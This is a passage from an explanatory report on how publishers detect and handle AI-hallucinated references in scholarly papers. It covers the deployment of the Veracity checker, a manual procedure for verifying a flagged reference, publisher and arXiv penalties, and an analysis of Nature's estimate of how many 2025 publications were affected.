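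Other publishers can get the checks through ScholarOne, a submission system more than 20 years old. Its owner, Silverchair, announced the first link to Alchemist Review on 25 March 2025 in *Strategic Partnership Brings AI-Powered Peer Review Support for Publishers' Submission Workflows* (2025). At first, only selected customers could try it. The companies announced a fuller, two-way connection on Silverchair's news page on 9 March 2026, and any ScholarOne customer can now sign up.

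Silverchair says the new connection gives thousands of editors access to Veracity. That is the number who could potentially use it, since editors see the results only if their publisher has signed up. Silverchair has not said how many publishers have signed up.

Four other publishers agreed to pilots. Hum announced that Oxford University Press would test Alchemist Review on a limited set of journal content and work with ScholarOne on returning the results to the submission system. Hum also arranged a trial on two of the American Society for Microbiology's 16 journals, using a custom link built with the company ChronosHub. Hum's *SPIE to Pilot Alchemist Review* describes a test on two optics journals whose submissions had grown significantly over two years. The engineering organisation IEEE had already begun its pilot when Hum announced it, but neither party stated how many journals it covered.

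Only the IEEE pilot has a reasonably firm date, September 2025, when Digital Scholarship reported it in *IEEE Launches Pilot with Hum's Alchemist Review*. Oxford was among the early adopters by 5 September, when Simis (2025) listed it in *Spotlight on*. The microbiology and SPIE pilots probably came no later than IEEE's. Their announcements appear below IEEE's in the list of posts that accompanies Bennett's *Using AI to Recruit and Nurture the Next Generation of Reviewers* on Hum's blog, and the list seems to run from newest to oldest.

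The fullest account of what happened in a pilot is Hum's *Building AI into Editorial Workflows*, which summarises a talk by Hum's Dustin Smith and Ann Michael of AIP Publishing. AIP began with a few journals and five or six motivated editors who had chosen to take part. They ran into several problems:

- Early versions took up to five days to process a manuscript.
- Editors couldn't search for a manuscript by its ID number, which caused "intense frustration" until Hum added the feature.
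- The screen showed too much at once, so Hum reduced it to the main indicators and let editors open the details.
- Many senior editors dismissed the AI-written summaries as redundant.
- People expected error rates close to zero from the first day.

Hum deserves credit for publishing these complaints, but its account contains no results for the reference checks. It also describes volunteers, who are likely to be more patient with new software than the average editor. The complaint about summaries may favour reference checking. Hum responded to it by concentrating on analysis that people couldn't practically do themselves, and looking up 60 references in several databases is that kind of work.

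Michael's advice to tolerate imperfection at the start is sensible for a summary, which an editor can compare with the manuscript in a few minutes. It's harder to accept when a tool flags a cited paper as possibly invented, since a false alarm could harm an honest author.

Simis, Hum's marketing director, wrote that Alchemist Review cuts decision times by 20–40%, in a profile of the product as a finalist for an ALPSP innovation award. The profile didn't give the number of manuscripts or the method of comparison. The figure doesn't measure how often the flags are wrong, and because the product also summarises papers and assesses their methods, nobody can tell how much of the saving, if any, comes from the reference checks.

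The promise of speed also fits poorly with careful checking. In the announcement of the fuller ScholarOne link, Smith complained that editors spend half an hour on papers they should have rejected "in sixty seconds". An editor can reject a paper that quickly if it's plainly outside the journal's scope, but can't search several databases for a missing article in that time. Eggleton writes that IOP's checks still rely on human verification. A journal that wants both speed and careful checking should let editors decide quickly whether a paper is in scope, and set aside separate time to check flagged references.

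None of these announcements gives the number of references the software flagged or how many of those flags were false alarms. IOP is well placed to publish these figures, since it runs the checks routinely and has people verify the results.

### Before publication

On 11 June 2026 AIP Publishing (2026) announced that it would bring Alchemist Review to AIP Conference Proceedings, a series with more than 100,000 articles in over 1,700 volumes. The software will check papers for serious scientific and integrity problems before publication. AIP did not give a starting date or say whether it will use the software on every volume.

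A late check makes sense for conference papers because AIP's editorial office is the only point they all pass through. The papers come from many conferences, each with its own organisers, editors and review process, so AIP can't assume that every conference checked references to the same standard.

Journals have a different reason to check late. Reference lists change during peer review, and a check at submission can't catch references added later. Reviewers and editors suggest works to cite, and Eggleton notes that authors may feel obliged to add them even if they think the citations are unnecessary. Eggleton also describes businesses that sell guaranteed citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50, and says that editors and reviewers working for them may insert the references. Hum does not say whether Alchemist Review checks revised versions.

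Bought citations usually point to real papers, so a late check that the works exist would pass them too. To catch them, an editor would have to compare the final reference list with the submitted one and ask why each new reference was added.

Checking references only before publication would save staff time, but reviewers would already have read papers that an earlier check might have stopped. Suppose that a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts a year and accepts 250, and that its staff need ten minutes to deal with the flags on each one. Waiting until acceptance would save them 750 checks, or 125 hours. Hum estimates that peer reviewers worldwide spend 130 million hours a year on 22 million reviews, or about six hours per review. With two reviewers, each manuscript takes about 12 hours to review, so the early check would save more time than the extra 125 hours it required if it stopped 11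 manuscripts that would otherwise have gone to review. However, the publisher would pay for the extra staff time, while the time saved would be the reviewers'.

Most journals would probably do best to check the whole reference list at submission and only the new or altered references after acceptance. The second check would be short, and it would cover the list that readers see.

### Does Alchemist Review still include Grounded AI's checks?

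A publisher that buys Alchemist Review doesn't necessarily get Veracity. Hum named Grounded AI in most, but not all, of its early announcements and tends to leave it out of more recent ones.

| Deployment | Date announced | Status when announced | Grounded AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarOne, first link | March 2025 | Limited release | Yes |
| Oxford University Press | By September 2025 | Pilot about to begin | Yes |
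| American Society for Microbiology | Probably by September 2025 | Pilot about to begin | Yes |
| SPIE | Probably by September 2025 | Pilot planned | No |
| IEEE | September 2025 | Pilot under way | Yes |
| IOP Publishing | December 2025 | Expansion of existing use | Yes, as a co-developer |
| ScholarOne, fuller link | March 2026 | Open to customers who sign up | No |
| AIP Conference Proceedings | June 2026 | Planned | No |

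The lack of a mention of Grounded AI is weak evidence that its checks weren't included. SPIE's pilot included a search for unresolved citations. In July 2025 Hum advertised the product's citation validation as "Powered by Grounded AI" and had no evident reason to give SPIE a different version. The fuller ScholarOne integration flags fabricated references and retracted papers, so it includes some kind of reference check.

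It is less certain whether AIP Conference Proceedings uses Grounded AI's checks, because AIP's announcement mentions neither Grounded AI nor references. Hum's FAQ still credited Grounded AI with the citation checks in August 2026, two months after that announcement. If AIP takes the standard product, its papers would have gone through those checks until at least August.

The publishers in the table may have stopped using Grounded AI's checks since August without any public notice. By October Hum no longer named Grounded AI on its product page, and the later FAQ doesn't name it either. For data protection, the publishers also need to know which company processes their reference lists.

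### The claim of eleven users

According to Knowledgespeak's report on Beilstein, eleven academic publishers and software vendors use Veracity to check submissions as they arrive. The report doesn't name them. It is undated but was online by 5 June 2026, so the figure comes from some earlier point.

The organisations named in public announcements add up to the same number. Beilstein, eWorkflow, SciFlow and Hum work with Grounded AI directly. AIP Publishing, IOP Publishing, the American Physical Society, Oxford University Press, the American Society for Microbiology, SPIE and IEEE have used or agreed to test Alchemist Review. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Grounded AI may count unannounced customers and may leave out those that reach it through Hum. SciFlow was still planning its integration in March 2026, so it may not have been a user when the company made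 the count.

Three of the eleven users are software vendors, and at least four of the publishers were only running or planning pilots when Hum announced them. So even if the two lists match, they don't show that eleven publishers check all their submissions. The clearest cases of routine use are eWorkflow and IOP. The only later deployment with a known date is AIP Conference Proceedings, which extends the product to another part of a publisher that had helped to develop it.

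## Confirming a flagged reference and deciding what to do

When Veracity or another checker flags a reference, somebody still has to check whether the cited work exists. If it does, finding it usually takes a minute or two. Deciding what to do about an invented reference is harder, because publishers follow different rules and researchers disagree about how serious the fault is.

### Looking for the work by hand

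*Nature*'s news team followed a fixed procedure when it checked suspicious references, and Naddaf and Quill present it as a flowchart. An editor can follow the same steps with a web browser:

1. Try the link or DOI. If it leads to the cited work, the reference is sound.
2. If it doesn't, search the web for the title.
3. If the search fails, go to the cited journal's archive and look in the stated volume and issue. If the article isn't there, record the reference as invalid.
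4. If the archive is out of reach, record "unable to check" and move on to the next reference.

The third step gives the strongest evidence. The news site Retraction Watch describes how Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, used it to check references in an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. A colleague had asked for two recent papers from the article's reference list. Waite opened the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. She then searched for the rest of the list and discovered that 12 of the 14 references didn't exist.

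An author may also have given the wrong volume for a real article, so it's worth searching the journal's website by title before recording a reference as invalid.

Editors need to adapt the procedure in two ways. At the first step, they should compare the title on the page with the title in the reference, because a working DOI can lead to an unrelated article, as it did in Morley's thyroid example. They also need an extra outcome for references that cite real works but get details wrong. *Nature*'s team only wanted to know whether each work existed, so the reference to the *Diabetes* article would have passed despite listing the wrong authors, whereas a journal has to get those names corrected.

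"Unable to check" should stay a separate result. The team could not reach a verdict on 13 of the 100 papers it examined, partly because some references were to non-English regional journals. An editor who counted such references as invalid would penalise authors for citing journals that are hard to reach.

### Why tools flag sound references

Tay tested 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, and the checking service Scholar Sidekick flagged seven as particularly suspicious. Tay found that all seven were real works. Some had changed title between versions, as often happens when a preprint becomes a journal article. Others had no DOI, so the service had to rely on the title alone. Some references also had the wrong first author, often because of how the name was formatted, or a word missing from the title, such as "Cite Unseen" exported as "Unseen".

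Seven cases from a different tool can't show how often Veracity makes these mistakes, but the same difficulties affect any software that compares references with database records. Unusual formatting also causes mistakes, as it did with Veracity in the *Nature* analysis.

Very new papers are also harder to match. A journal may put an article online before assigning it a volume and page numbers, so a citation of the early version will differ from the final record. Some databases may not have added the article yet. The DOI is usually enough to confirm the reference, and if there isn't one, the journal's page of forthcoming articles may be.

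When a cited journal is in another language, the author may have translated the title into English while the database holds only the original. The editor can ask the author for the original title and search for that. Extraction errors are the easiest to rule out. If the tool shows the title it searched for, the editor can compare it with the manuscript entry to see whether the software cut it short or joined two entries.

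A link that fails to find a reference is weak evidence that the reference is fabricated. In 2026 *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz and colleagues about fabricated references in biomedical papers. A reader commented below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the Google Scholar links for two of the letter's own ten references found no matching article.

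### Records that make a false reference look real

An editor can also make the opposite mistake and accept an invented work as real. Google Scholar's "CITATION" entries, like the one for the paper with 43 citations, often mislead editors in this way. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of references in four large collections of papers, found signs that hallucinated references are already becoming embedded in Google Scholar.

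Tay explains how such entries can spread to other systems. Many publishing platforms add a button beside each reference to search for the work in the reader's library. If the work is invented, the library system may use only the details in the reference to create a page that looks like a normal catalogue record, with an option to request a copy.

A "CITATION" entry doesn't prove that a work is fake either. Tay's own blog posts have such entries because scholarly papers have cited the posts, which Google Scholar does not index.

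Links in published papers can also mislead. Another reader of Retraction Watch's article suspected that publishers' software adds many of the identifiers in published reference lists, and that it sometimes attaches a real paper's identifier to an invented reference. Tay describes the same risk in citation indexes that match references too loosely. An editor checking a published paper should therefore not assume that the author supplied the link.

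The safest rule is to accept only the work itself, or a record from somebody who has it, as proof that a cited work exists. That could be the article on the publisher's website, a copy in a repository, or a catalogue entry from a library that holds the book. A list of papers that cite the work isn't enough, however long it is.

### Asking the author

If the manual steps fail to find a cited paper, it makes sense to ask the author who cited it for a copy. An author who has read the paper should be able to produce it, while an editor may search for hours without proving that it doesn't exist.

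Many authors will say that a tool altered genuine references while formatting or translating the manuscript, and this does happen. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report about Waite had asked an LLM to convert a bibliography to another citation style and found that it had inserted works that did not exist. The reader caught the mistake before publication, but only after a draft had gone out and the peer reviewers had missed it.

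*PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026, nine months after publishing it, despite a similar explanation from its authors. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), the authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references and had not checked the result. Searches of public databases did not find most of the dozen or so works listed. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, against the journal's rules, so the case doesn't show whether the references alone would have led to a retraction.

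Editors can test this kind of explanation. Each PubMed ID belongs to a single record, so authors who really started from a list of IDs can share it. The editor can then look up the intended papers in minutes. Authors who blame a translation tool should have the earlier draft or their reference manager's files. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher has corrected papers whose authors could document what went wrong and show that the rest of the work was reliable. More often, Graf said, such references reflect broader problems with the content.

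The *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* author told Retraction Watch that the journal had received the wrong draft by mistake. She supplied a new list of 21 sources and PDFs, but the reporters could verify only four of the sources, and most of the PDFs did not match the list. A third list, of 25 sources, appeared to be entirely real. The author said that the text and all its claims remained unchanged. This suggests that somebody found sources for claims that were already written, which is hard to reconcile with the usual purpose of references. The journal later retracted the article.

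An editor should therefore ask for the files as well as an explanation, and check the files against the original reference list. A list of real papers assembled after the query doesn't show what the author read before writing. An apology doesn't help an editor tell honest authors from dishonest ones because, according to Eggleton, every author IOP questions claims to have been careless.

### What publishers do with confirmed cases

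| Organisation | False reference in a submission | False reference in a published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission | Corrects the paper if the authors can document the cause and the rest is reliable |
| Sage | May reject, or ask for a revision if the conclusions stand and nothing suggests wider misconduct | No general rule in its statement to *Nature* |
| Taylor & Francis | As Sage, but usually rejects if such references are more than a small proportion or seriously affect the manuscript | No general rule in its statements, but retracted an editorial in 2026 |
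| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues | No general rule in its statement to *Nature* |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects and bars resubmission | Not stated |
| IOP Publishing | Usually rejects, with possible further sanctions | May retract |

All of these rules except IOP's come from what spokespeople and editors told reporters in April and May 2026. Such summaries leave out exceptions and can go out of date, so an author or editor should check the journal's current instructions.

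The publishers' statements differ most in how much discretion they give editors. Springer Nature's makes no exception for minor cases at submission, while Sage and Taylor & Francis consider whether the fault affects the conclusions. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns articles with concerning references to their authors, but it didn't specify what percentage counts as the "small proportion" it tolerates. Wiley's statement covers only minor issues, so it doesn't show what the company does when half of a paper's references are invented.

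Rules can also differ within a single publisher. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, is much stricter than the journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis. She told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Authors cannot resubmit those manuscripts, even with corrected references. At another Taylor & Francis journal, an author with one invented reference might only have to revise the paper.

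IOP Publishing has used Grounded AI's checks on its submissions, so its policy, *Generative AI Tools*, is particularly relevant to Veracity users. The policy treats references to non-existent works as strong evidence of irresponsible AI use. Authors may use AI to format references, but they must verify every source against the original, so blaming the formatting tool would not excuse them. The policy exempts typing errors and mix-ups between two existing papers.

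That exemption is fair to honest authors but hard to apply. A Frankenstein reference may take its title from one real paper and its authors and journal from another, and a human mix-up would produce the same result. An innocent mistake is plausible if both papers are on the subject and the author can supply the intended one, but much less plausible if the parts come from four or five papers.

### arXiv's one-year ban

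arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, has one of the best-known penalties. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced it on the social network X in May 2026. In the wording quoted by 404 Media, the ban applies to submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check an LLM's output, and hallucinated references are among the examples. The penalty is a year's ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept any paper before the author can post it.

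By July, arXiv was describing a somewhat milder rule. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. arXiv will require peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts that condition after three such submissions. Dietterich had made the condition sound automatic and open-ended. Sigurðsson's account is later and more detailed, so it is probably the better guide. Tay points out that the original announcement was a thread on X, not a formal page on arXiv's website.

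arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration, though it may suspend that person too.

Neither Dietterich nor Sigurðsson said how many false references it takes to justify a ban. A single one is weak grounds, because the ban is for unchecked AI output and people also copy false references from each other. An author who copied the reference to the non-existent paper with 43 citations from someone else's list would have been careless, but might not have used an LLM. Dietterich told Nature that moderators will consider appeals, which should help such authors if they can show where the reference came from.

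Natalie Khalil, whose company Reviewer 3 sells AI tools for peer review, objected that banned researchers will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to host their work. His main argument is that authors who skip such a simple check have probably skipped others, which makes their work harder to trust. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale.

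### From discovery to correction at the *International Dental Journal*

A published error can be corrected, as happened with the reference that Guillaume Cabanac did not recognise. It appeared in a paper by Brett Duane of Trinity College Dublin and two co-authors about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Cabanac learned of it from a Google Scholar alert that he had been cited. In January 2026 he reported the false reference on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. In March the journal corrected the reference to cite his 2021 preprint.

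Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the authors had used ChatGPT to help find possible references, which they had all "independently reviewed and verified". He said that somebody had inadvertently added the faulty one during drafting and that it did not affect the paper's conclusions. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because anyone who had followed the DOI would have seen that it did not lead to Cabanac's preprint. The most likely explanation is that this reference was missed in the check.

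The reference could be corrected because the preprint was real, even though the details given for it were false. But correcting the details doesn't show that the preprint supports the sentence that cites it. Cabanac was surprised by the citation because his research is about spotting fabricated papers and rarely involves dentistry. In a case like this, an editor should ask the authors why they cited the work, and remove the reference if they have no good answer.

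The case also depended on luck, because Cabanac studies faulty papers, had alerts switched on and knew where to report the problem. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that when an editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* found false references, the editor wrote to the researchers named in them, including Sarah Richardson. This takes a journal a few emails and gives those researchers a chance to look for other papers that contain the same reference.

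### Correction or retraction

Journals can take much longer than two months to update a paper. In November 2025, a paper in Springer Nature's *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* cited a non-existent *Nature* article by Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch. The journal still had not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

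A *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues identified fabricated references in 2,810 papers. As of February 2026, before the audit appeared, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of those papers. Many of the publishers may not have known about the problem, so the figure is better evidence that they weren't finding these references in their back catalogues than that they were ignoring complaints.

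Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue in a commentary published with the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Authors take responsibility for a whole paper when they put their names to it, and retractions might make others check their reference lists more carefully. Topaz told Retraction Watch that retraction is right when the false references are central to the conclusions, and gave the example of a paper in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Topaz thinks a correction may be more proportionate when only one or two incidental references are false. The audit found only one or two false references in 91% of the papers it identified.

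Cabanac takes a harder line than Topaz. He compares a paper with hallucinated references to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts" and thinks it should not be in the literature. Still, he proposes that the publisher should first issue a prompt expression of concern, then assess whether to correct the paper or retract it.

Topaz's approach seems fairer for the final decision, because automatic retraction would treat a paper with one faulty reference in its introduction the same as a review whose evidence base is invented. Cabanac's first step, an expression of concern, is useful under any rule because it warns readers while the journal investigates. The researcher Mohammad Hosseini adds that a journal must publish a correction even if the false reference did not affect the findings and the authors disclosed their use of AI. If the journal changed the reference list quietly, readers who had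 already copied the reference would never find out.

False references are worse when their cause is unexplained than when it is documented. In November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom that the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* had written for their own journal. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the editors could not explain how multiple fake references had got into it.

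### When an invented reference counts as misconduct

US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. To find misconduct, an institution must also show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026), David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, and Hosseini argue that some hallucinated references meet this definition, although they once thought that none did. Most references give credit or background, and inventing one of these is poor scholarship. But in a review article or a study of publication patterns, the authors analyse the cited papers as data, so inventing those papers is fabricating data.

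Their example is a review of 100 articles on a drug, five of which mention a particular side effect. If an LLM invented those five, the review would report the side effect in 5% of the articles even though the real literature provides no evidence of it. A false reference in the introduction to a laboratory study would not change the study's results.

The review may not have been meant to deceive anyone, so the argument depends on recklessness, which US health research rules define as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini reason that because LLMs are now well known to invent references, a researcher who uses one without checking its output is indifferent to that risk.

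Authors who gave a tool genuine references to format can fairly deny that they invented anything on purpose. By Resnik and Hosseini's reasoning, they could still be reckless because they did not check the output. But someone who supplies real PubMed IDs has less reason to expect invented papers than someone who asks a chatbot for sources, and a university might find the first person careless rather than reckless. Universities have few precedents because findings of misconduct based on recklessness alone are rare.

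The argument also fits American rules better than European ones. The US definition of research data covers factual material needed to validate findings. Resnik and Hosseini present an EU definition as similar, but it refers to documents "other than scientific publications", which could be read as excluding the papers in a review.

Resnik and Hosseini answer two objections. The first is that they stretch a definition written long before LLMs, and they reply that they are applying an existing rule to a new situation. The second is that universities would be overwhelmed with accusations. They reply that they don't want universities to search old papers for offenders, and that most hallucinated references would not meet the definition. The cases that do meet it may still be fairly common, because Topaz's group found that the fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

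A journal can act without settling any of this. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it occurred. An editor can correct or retract the paper based on whether it is still reliable, and can send the evidence to the authors' university if the false references served as data.

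### Requiring the full text of every source

Alex Glynn (2025), a librarian at the University of Louisville, proposes in *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations* that journals require authors to submit a copy of every cited source with their manuscript. This would put the burden of proof on authors from the start. The files would be available to editors and reviewers but not to the public. For a book, the relevant chapter would be enough, and authors could scan or photograph works that exist only on paper.

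Glynn takes the idea partly from *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case in New York in which two lawyers cited judgments that ChatGPT had invented. When neither the opposing side nor the court could find the judgments, the lawyers had to provide copies. They could produce only excerpts, which ChatGPT had also invented.

The main attraction is that reviewers could use the files to check a doubtful claim against its source, as well as to confirm that the source exists. A search for a DOI doesn't let them read the source. Glynn argues that the extra work for authors is small, because responsible researchers already have the full text of what they cite.

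The work adds up, though. If a manuscript has 60 references and finding and uploading each file takes two minutes, that is two hours per manuscript, or 2,000 hours a year for a journal with 1,000 annual submissions. If the journal accepts 250 of them, authors will have spent 1,500 of those hours on papers that were rejected. Somebody, or some software, would also have to confirm that each file is the work cited.

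Copyright can also keep authors from supplying copies of their sources. Glynn points to a 2013 ruling in which an American court allowed a law firm to copy scientific articles for patent applications, partly because the copies served as evidence that the articles existed. Not every country has such an exception, so Glynn would let authors declare and justify any source they can't supply, and have editors check only those.

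The proposal would stop most accidentally invented references, but it is weaker against deliberate fraud than when Glynn made it. Glynn argued that dishonest authors would have to fabricate entire articles, which would remove the convenience of using AI. An LLM can now write a plausible article in minutes, and an editor who saw only the PDF might accept it, so the editor would still have to look for the article on the journal's website.

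A journal could get much of the benefit by asking for the full text of flagged references only. This is closer to *Mata v. Avianca*, where the lawyers had to supply the judgments that nobody could find. If a checker flagged three references per manuscript, the same journal's authors would spend about 100 hours a year on uploads instead of 2,000. The journal would still miss any invented reference that the checker did not flag.

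In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis suggests an alternative that needs no full texts. Manuscripts would include, for each reference with a DOI, the metadata held by the agency that registered it. Software could compare each reference with its metadata and list the remaining references for manual checking. Spinellis doubts that this is worth much, however, because a correct reference can still fail to support the claim. He would prefer journals to demand fewer references, and notes that Einstein's paper on special relativity has none. Shorter lists would give editors less to check, but a systematic review can't leave out the studies it analyses, and inventing those references does the most harm.

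## What the Nature analysis shows about the tool and the literature

The *Nature* analysis is the best public evidence of Veracity's accuracy, because reporters from outside Grounded AI checked the tool's results by hand. The analysis also produced the estimate of more than 110,000 affected publications, but that figure depends on several untested assumptions.

### The sample and the risk score

Grounded AI randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 from five large publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. It selected the same number from each publisher for each month, using Crossref and Europe PMC, a repository of open-access biomedical articles. The sample included journal papers, book chapters and conference proceedings, and covered all the subjects in which the five companies publish.

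Grounded AI ran the publications through Veracity and gave each one a risk score. According to Naddaf and Quill, the score depended on how many references had major issues and how likely AI was to have caused them. To estimate that likelihood, the company had two AI models write 20,000 synthetic papers and recorded which citation errors were most common.

A machine made every error in the synthetic papers, so they show how often AI makes each type of error. But a score also needs to reflect how often people make the same errors. Suppose that dead DOIs appear in 10% of AI-written references and 5% of human ones, while invented co-authors appear in 10% of AI-written references and 0.1% of human ones. The two errors are equally common in the synthetic papers, but an invented co-author is far better evidence of AI. Grounded AI may have used older papers to measure human error rates, since Morley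 told *Nature* that his team saw different types of problem before LLMs spread. The company hasn't published the figures.

The synthetic papers may also have come from a single supplier's models. Morley (2026) wrote in *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature*, posted online the day after the *Nature* article, that the company generated them through ChatGPT's API. If both models were OpenAI's, the score may be worse at detecting errors typical of other companies' models.

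### What the manual checks found

*Nature*'s reporters themselves looked for the works cited in the 100 publications with the highest risk scores. They confirmed that 65 contained at least one invalid reference. In 22, the suspicious references pointed to real works, so these were false alarms. The other 13 remained unclear, in some cases because a person could plausibly have made the errors.

Veracity's precision among these 100 publications was therefore between 65% and 78%, depending on how many of the unclear cases were invalid. Precision was measured per publication, not per reference. A paper with at least one invalid reference counted as a success, even if Veracity had also flagged nine sound ones. If all the works a paper cited existed, it counted as a false alarm, even if Veracity had correctly flagged a wrong DOI.

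An editor who uses Veracity every day should expect lower precision than the reporters found, because they looked only at the most suspicious 2.5% of the sample. In a similar study, *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used their own software to flag references in papers from computational linguistics conferences, then checked all 2,950 flagged papers by hand. All ten papers with nine or more flags contained a false reference, compared with 61% of papers with four flags and 5% of papers with one.

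Veracity is different software, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. The pattern probably still holds, because many false alarms come from accidents such as a badly extracted title, and several such accidents rarely happen in one paper.

The analysis doesn't show Veracity's recall, because the reporters left about 3,900 publications unchecked. Some of these had flags but lower scores, and others may contain invalid references that Veracity passed as sound. To measure how many it missed, somebody would have to check a large random selection of the low-scoring publications by hand. Even if they checked 200 and all were clean, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or almost 60 more affected publications in the sample.

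### From 65 publications to 110,000

Sixty-five out of 4,000 is 1.6%, which would be about 114,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025. The sample was slightly larger than 4,000, and a sample of about 4,130 would give 110,000, which Naddaf and Quill report as a rough minimum.

For a simple random sample, in which each of the 7 million publications had the same chance of selection, the 95% range would be about 89,000 to 145,000. This range accounts only for chance in which publications were selected. It is too narrow here because the actual sample differed from a simple random sample in several ways.

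The analysis sampled equal numbers of publications from each publisher, so a small publisher counts as much as a large one. For example, if the smallest of the five accounted for 25 of the 65 affected publications and the others for 10 each, its rate would be 3.1% and theirs 1.25%. If it produced only 4% of the group's publications, the correct rate for the group would be 1.3% instead of 1.6%, and the estimate would fall to about 93,000. *Nature* didn't publish the number of affected publications for each publisher, so outsiders can't make this correction.

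Naddaf and Quill report no clear trend across the five publishers, each of which had more than five publications with references that the reporters couldn't validate. But this is weak evidence that the publishers are equally affected. The analysis covered about 800 publications from each, so a publisher with the average rate could have had anywhere from about 6 to 20 affected publications by chance.

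The estimate also assumes that other publishers have the same rate as these five, which account for only part of the literature. Using Europe PMC may also have given biomedicine extra weight. Finally, some of the 7 million publications, such as short editorials, have no reference list. If the sample left these out and they make up a fifth of the total, the estimate should be about 91,000.

Despite these limitations, it is reasonable to conclude from the estimate that invalid references affected roughly 100,000 or more publications in 2025. Naddaf and Quill word their main finding more cautiously, as "at least tens of thousands".

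### Reasons the true figure may be higher

Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told *Nature* that the true number is almost certainly higher, because large publishers have more resources for checking references than small ones. Computer science might also have a higher rate than other fields, since its authors use LLMs heavily.

A stronger reason is that the reporters stopped after 100 publications. Grounded AI found a few hundred more with some risk of hallucinated references. The score also rose with the number of faulty references, so a paper with only one would tend to rank low. The *Lancet* audit suggests that such papers are common.

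Sakai and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many affected papers the reporters missed. Sakai and colleagues would have found about 46% of the affected papers in their study if they had checked only the 2.5% with the most flags. If the reporters found the same share, their sample contained about 141 affected publications, not just the 65 they found, and the estimate for the literature would be nearly 250,000. This is probably too high, because Grounded AI ranked papers by the type of error as well as the number, which should have moved more of the affected ones to the top.

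In his post, Morley estimated that hundreds of thousands of papers in 2025 had "hallucinated citation issues". For that to be true, the sample would have to contain at least 114 affected publications, 49 more than the reporters confirmed. The lower-ranked publications could easily contain the other 49, so the claim is plausible, but nobody has checked them. Morley may also have counted more kinds of fault, since his post refers to "fake/frankenstein citations", and his company has used "Frankenstein" to describe real works cited with the wrong authors.

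Grounded AI sells a remedy, so it has a commercial interest in a high number. In a trade article that promotes Veracity, Morley calls the problem "entirely solvable" with the right verification. The larger, unchecked number therefore deserves scepticism, but the company's interest doesn't cast much doubt on the 65 confirmed cases, which *Nature*'s staff judged for themselves. The company drew the sample and chose which 100 publications the reporters saw, but a poor choice would have lowered the count.

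*Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature, was one of the five companies in the sample, though Naddaf and Quill state that the news team is editorially independent.

### Flags in submissions

Shockman told *Nature* that Veracity flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions screened during publishers' pilots as it does in published work. Naddaf and Quill take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of these references before publication.

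Another explanation is that journals reject many manuscripts for being weak, and weak manuscripts probably contain more invalid references. Rejecting a manuscript removes its invalid references even if nobody at the journal noticed them. Shockman's comparison is also based on flags, not confirmed faults, and publishers that have a problem with references may be more likely to join a pilot.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit of 111 million references by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, supports this explanation. Among 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the rate of hallucinated references reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they must have rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons. An estimated 78.8% of non-existent references still got past moderation.

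Journals did little better with the papers they accepted. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints from bioRxiv, a biology server, that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Some of these may be real works that the software failed to match, which a journal would have no reason to remove. Even so, the result suggests that journals keep false references out mainly by rejecting whole manuscripts, and authors can submit a rejected manuscript elsewhere.

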